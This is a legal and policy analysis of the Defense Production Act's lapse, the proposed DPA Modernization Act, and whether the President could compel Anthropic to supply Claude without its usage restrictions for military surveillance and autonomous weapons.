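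Another lapse is possible, but it probably wouldn't last. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, and Congress revived it both times. The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and included the whole Gulf War, during which President George H. W. Bush used older laws to keep giving military orders priority.

### What a lapse would stop

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing unrated ones, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explained after the 2025 expiry. Rated contracts signed before the lapse remain in effect. The law firm thought agencies could arguably place new rated orders under an existing rated umbrella contract, since those orders would only carry out that contract.

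Four sections of the act never expire. The only one in Title I is section 104, which limits the President's powers and grants none. The other three cover protection from lawsuits, voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign investment. Trump's June plan to rebuild munitions stocks relied partly on voluntary agreements, so that part could continue. The power to demand information, which Biden used for his reporting order on AI, would lapse.

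The timing of an order could determine whether Anthropic had to fill it. Suppose the Pentagon placed a rated order for Claude on 1 December and Anthropic accepted it a week later. Anthropic would still have to perform after the act lapsed on 11 December, because the sunset clause in the U.S. Code protects any contract or "other obligation entered into" before that date. But if Anthropic had not yet accepted and had 15 working days to respond, it could wait until 22 December, when the government would no longer have the power to make it accept. The government might argue that the duty to accept began when the order arrived, but it is hard to say that a company has "entered into" an obligation before it has agreed to anything.

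An allocation order would raise a similar problem, since a company does not enter into a Commerce Department directive as it does a contract. Enforcement would also be harder, because the act's criminal penalty and its provision for court orders are not among the four permanent sections. The government could argue that carrying out a rated contract includes enforcing its priority. If a judge disagreed, officials would have to rely on ordinary contract law for anything the company did after the lapse.

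### The DPA Modernization Act

The main proposal for changing the act, H.R. 7688, would also extend it to 30 September 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with cosponsors from both parties on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the bill rewrites much of the act, which would take far more than a day to draft, and most of it concerns loans, subsidies and minerals.

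The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0. wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* dates the vote to 4 March, but the Congressional Research Service dates it to 15 April, when the committee formally reported the bill to the House. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June Davidson also filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would add his proposals to the defense bill. The Senate would still have to agree to them. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to reintroduce his proposals in the next one.

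According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would allow the President to use Title I only to address a national emergency or natural disaster he has declared, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. That would be a major new limit, but the bill's wording does not seem to be that restrictive.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), after the word "unless". That section already requires the President to make findings about scarcity and hardship, but only when he controls a material's distribution in the civilian market, and the bill keeps that limit. He would therefore need an emergency to ration copper among civilian factories, but not to put a priority rating on a Pentagon contract. Davidson's June amendment uses the same wording.

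The number of rated orders also supports the narrower reading. Haynes Boone cites a government audit that counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from 2018 to 2024, most presumably routine. Under the broader reading, officials would have to connect every such order to an emergency, even one for spare truck parts. It seems unlikely that 41 committee members would vote unanimously for that. Some may have thought they were voting for a broader limit, but a court would start with the text.

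### Would the bill have blocked an order to Anthropic?

Under the narrower reading, the emergency condition would not have helped Anthropic, because an order to supply the Pentagon would not have controlled the civilian market.

Even if Congress moved the condition to cover every Title I order, the President could probably meet it. Dozens of national emergencies are in force, most of them as a basis for economic sanctions. Presidents have kept renewing the one concerning Iran since the hostage crisis of 1979. The military was using Claude in operations in Iran within days of the ultimatum, so government lawyers could have argued that the order would help address that emergency.

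Anthropic could reply that the bill requires the President to use the powers "to address" the emergency, and that an old emergency about Iran has little to do with analyzing bulk data on Americans. That is a good argument about surveillance but a weaker one about weapons. The President could answer it by declaring a new emergency about military AI, which does not require Congress's approval. Congress could end that emergency over his objection only by overriding his veto.

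The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), which now lets the President act when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate". Had that change been in force, Anthropic could have pointed out that Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors, which makes an order to Anthropic hard to call necessary. But the President would still decide what is necessary, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already thinks that courts probably cannot review that decision.

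Other parts of the bill would have made Anthropic's position worse. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise tenfold, to $100,000. More importantly, agency heads with Title I powers could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up procurement of critical technologies. Many of Anthropic's best defenses come from Commerce's regulations, including the rule that allocation is a last resort and the requirement for a plan that specifies quantities. If Claude met the bill's definition of a critical technology, Commerce could perhaps waive those rules for a single order.

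Anthropic could contest that too, because the waiver is for "expediting" a purchase and the Pentagon already had Claude. Deleting two contract terms would not speed up delivery. But the company's defense would then depend on one word in a waiver clause, whereas today it can rely on the rules themselves.

The bill's section on financial support would also require agencies that buy software with money appropriated under the act to buy it off the shelf, unless no suitable product is available or another choice is more cost-effective or practicable. This requirement would not block the order Anthropic feared, which was to rebuild Claude without safeguards. It covers only purchases made with the act's own funds, and even then the exception would apply because no such version of Claude is sold off the shelf.

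Lawmakers from both parties had raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach before the deadline ran out, but the bill's changes to Title I do not address whether the President can make a company supply something it does not offer, or whether he can remove a supplier's limits on use. The ultimatum raised both questions, and in 2021 Baker had urged Congress to settle the first. Congress could settle either one by adding a sentence to section 101. It could, for example, bar the President from using the section to change a product's design or the uses its supplier permits, or it could expressly allow him to do so.

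### How broad the President's powers should be

Arguments for narrowing the act usually have little to do with AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a law for mobilizing industry in wartime has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow mainly objects that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider idea of national defense. Congress has encouraged this. One Senate bill would add housing to the act's definition of national defense, and H.R. 7688 would put more emphasis on public health.

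That complaint is mostly about Title III, but it also applies to compulsory orders under Title I. If housing and health count as national defense, the President can use Title I for them, and an AI company could receive an order that has nothing to do with the military.

Supporters of broad powers answer that nobody can predict the next crisis. Few people in 2021 would have predicted that the government would soon prioritize ingredients for baby formula. Under a strict emergency rule, a President might have to declare a national emergency over baby formula or wait for Congress while the shortage worsened. He would probably declare one, adding to the emergencies that remain in force indefinitely.

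War is the more obvious reason for keeping the powers broad. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that the war with Iran strained supplies of munitions, including critical interceptor missiles. A President who is running out of interceptors should not have to negotiate with every rocket motor supplier. But Trump chose voluntary agreements, so the episode is better evidence that the military needs the act than that it needs more power to compel suppliers.

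In nearly all the known cases, the government wanted more of something or wanted it sooner, which does not require the power to rewrite a product or its terms. Congress could leave the priority power as broad as it is now but specify that it does not override a supplier's limits on use. This change would cause a problem if the only maker of a vital system refused to let the military use it in a way the military needed. Congress could allow an override in that case, with conditions such as a written finding by the President and a report to Congress within days.

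### Who should set the rules for military AI

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, and the dispute with Anthropic illustrates why. In February, the limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on a contract, which in turn depended on whether Amodei and Hegseth could agree by a Friday deadline. Neither was elected, and Amodei answers to his company while Hegseth answers to the President.

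Contract limits are also fragile. Anthropic's two restrictions covered only the Pentagon's use of Claude, so they protected nobody once the Pentagon moved to other models. Pentagon policy is no more durable, since Hegseth changed it for every supplier with one memorandum and a successor could change it back with another. A statute would apply regardless of which model the military used or who ran the Pentagon.

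Congress could remove part of the disagreement by closing the gaps in the law that worried Amodei. If it required a warrant before an agency used AI to assemble purchased location records into a picture of an American's life, the Pentagon could have its "all lawful uses" clause, and the clause would exclude the kind of surveillance Anthropic most wanted to prevent. For autonomous weapons, Congress could require a level of testing before a model selects targets without human oversight. That would address Anthropic's doubts about reliability without giving a company the final decision.

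Congress moves more slowly than AI develops, so a rule written for today's models might be out of date within a year. Members also know less about how a model fails than the people who train it. They might write rules that Anthropic considers far too loose, and the company would again want to refuse something that is plainly legal. But Congress can revise such rules every year in the defense bill. It has less excuse for leaving the President's power over suppliers unclear, because it has renewed the act three times since November 2025 and changed little more than the expiration date each time.
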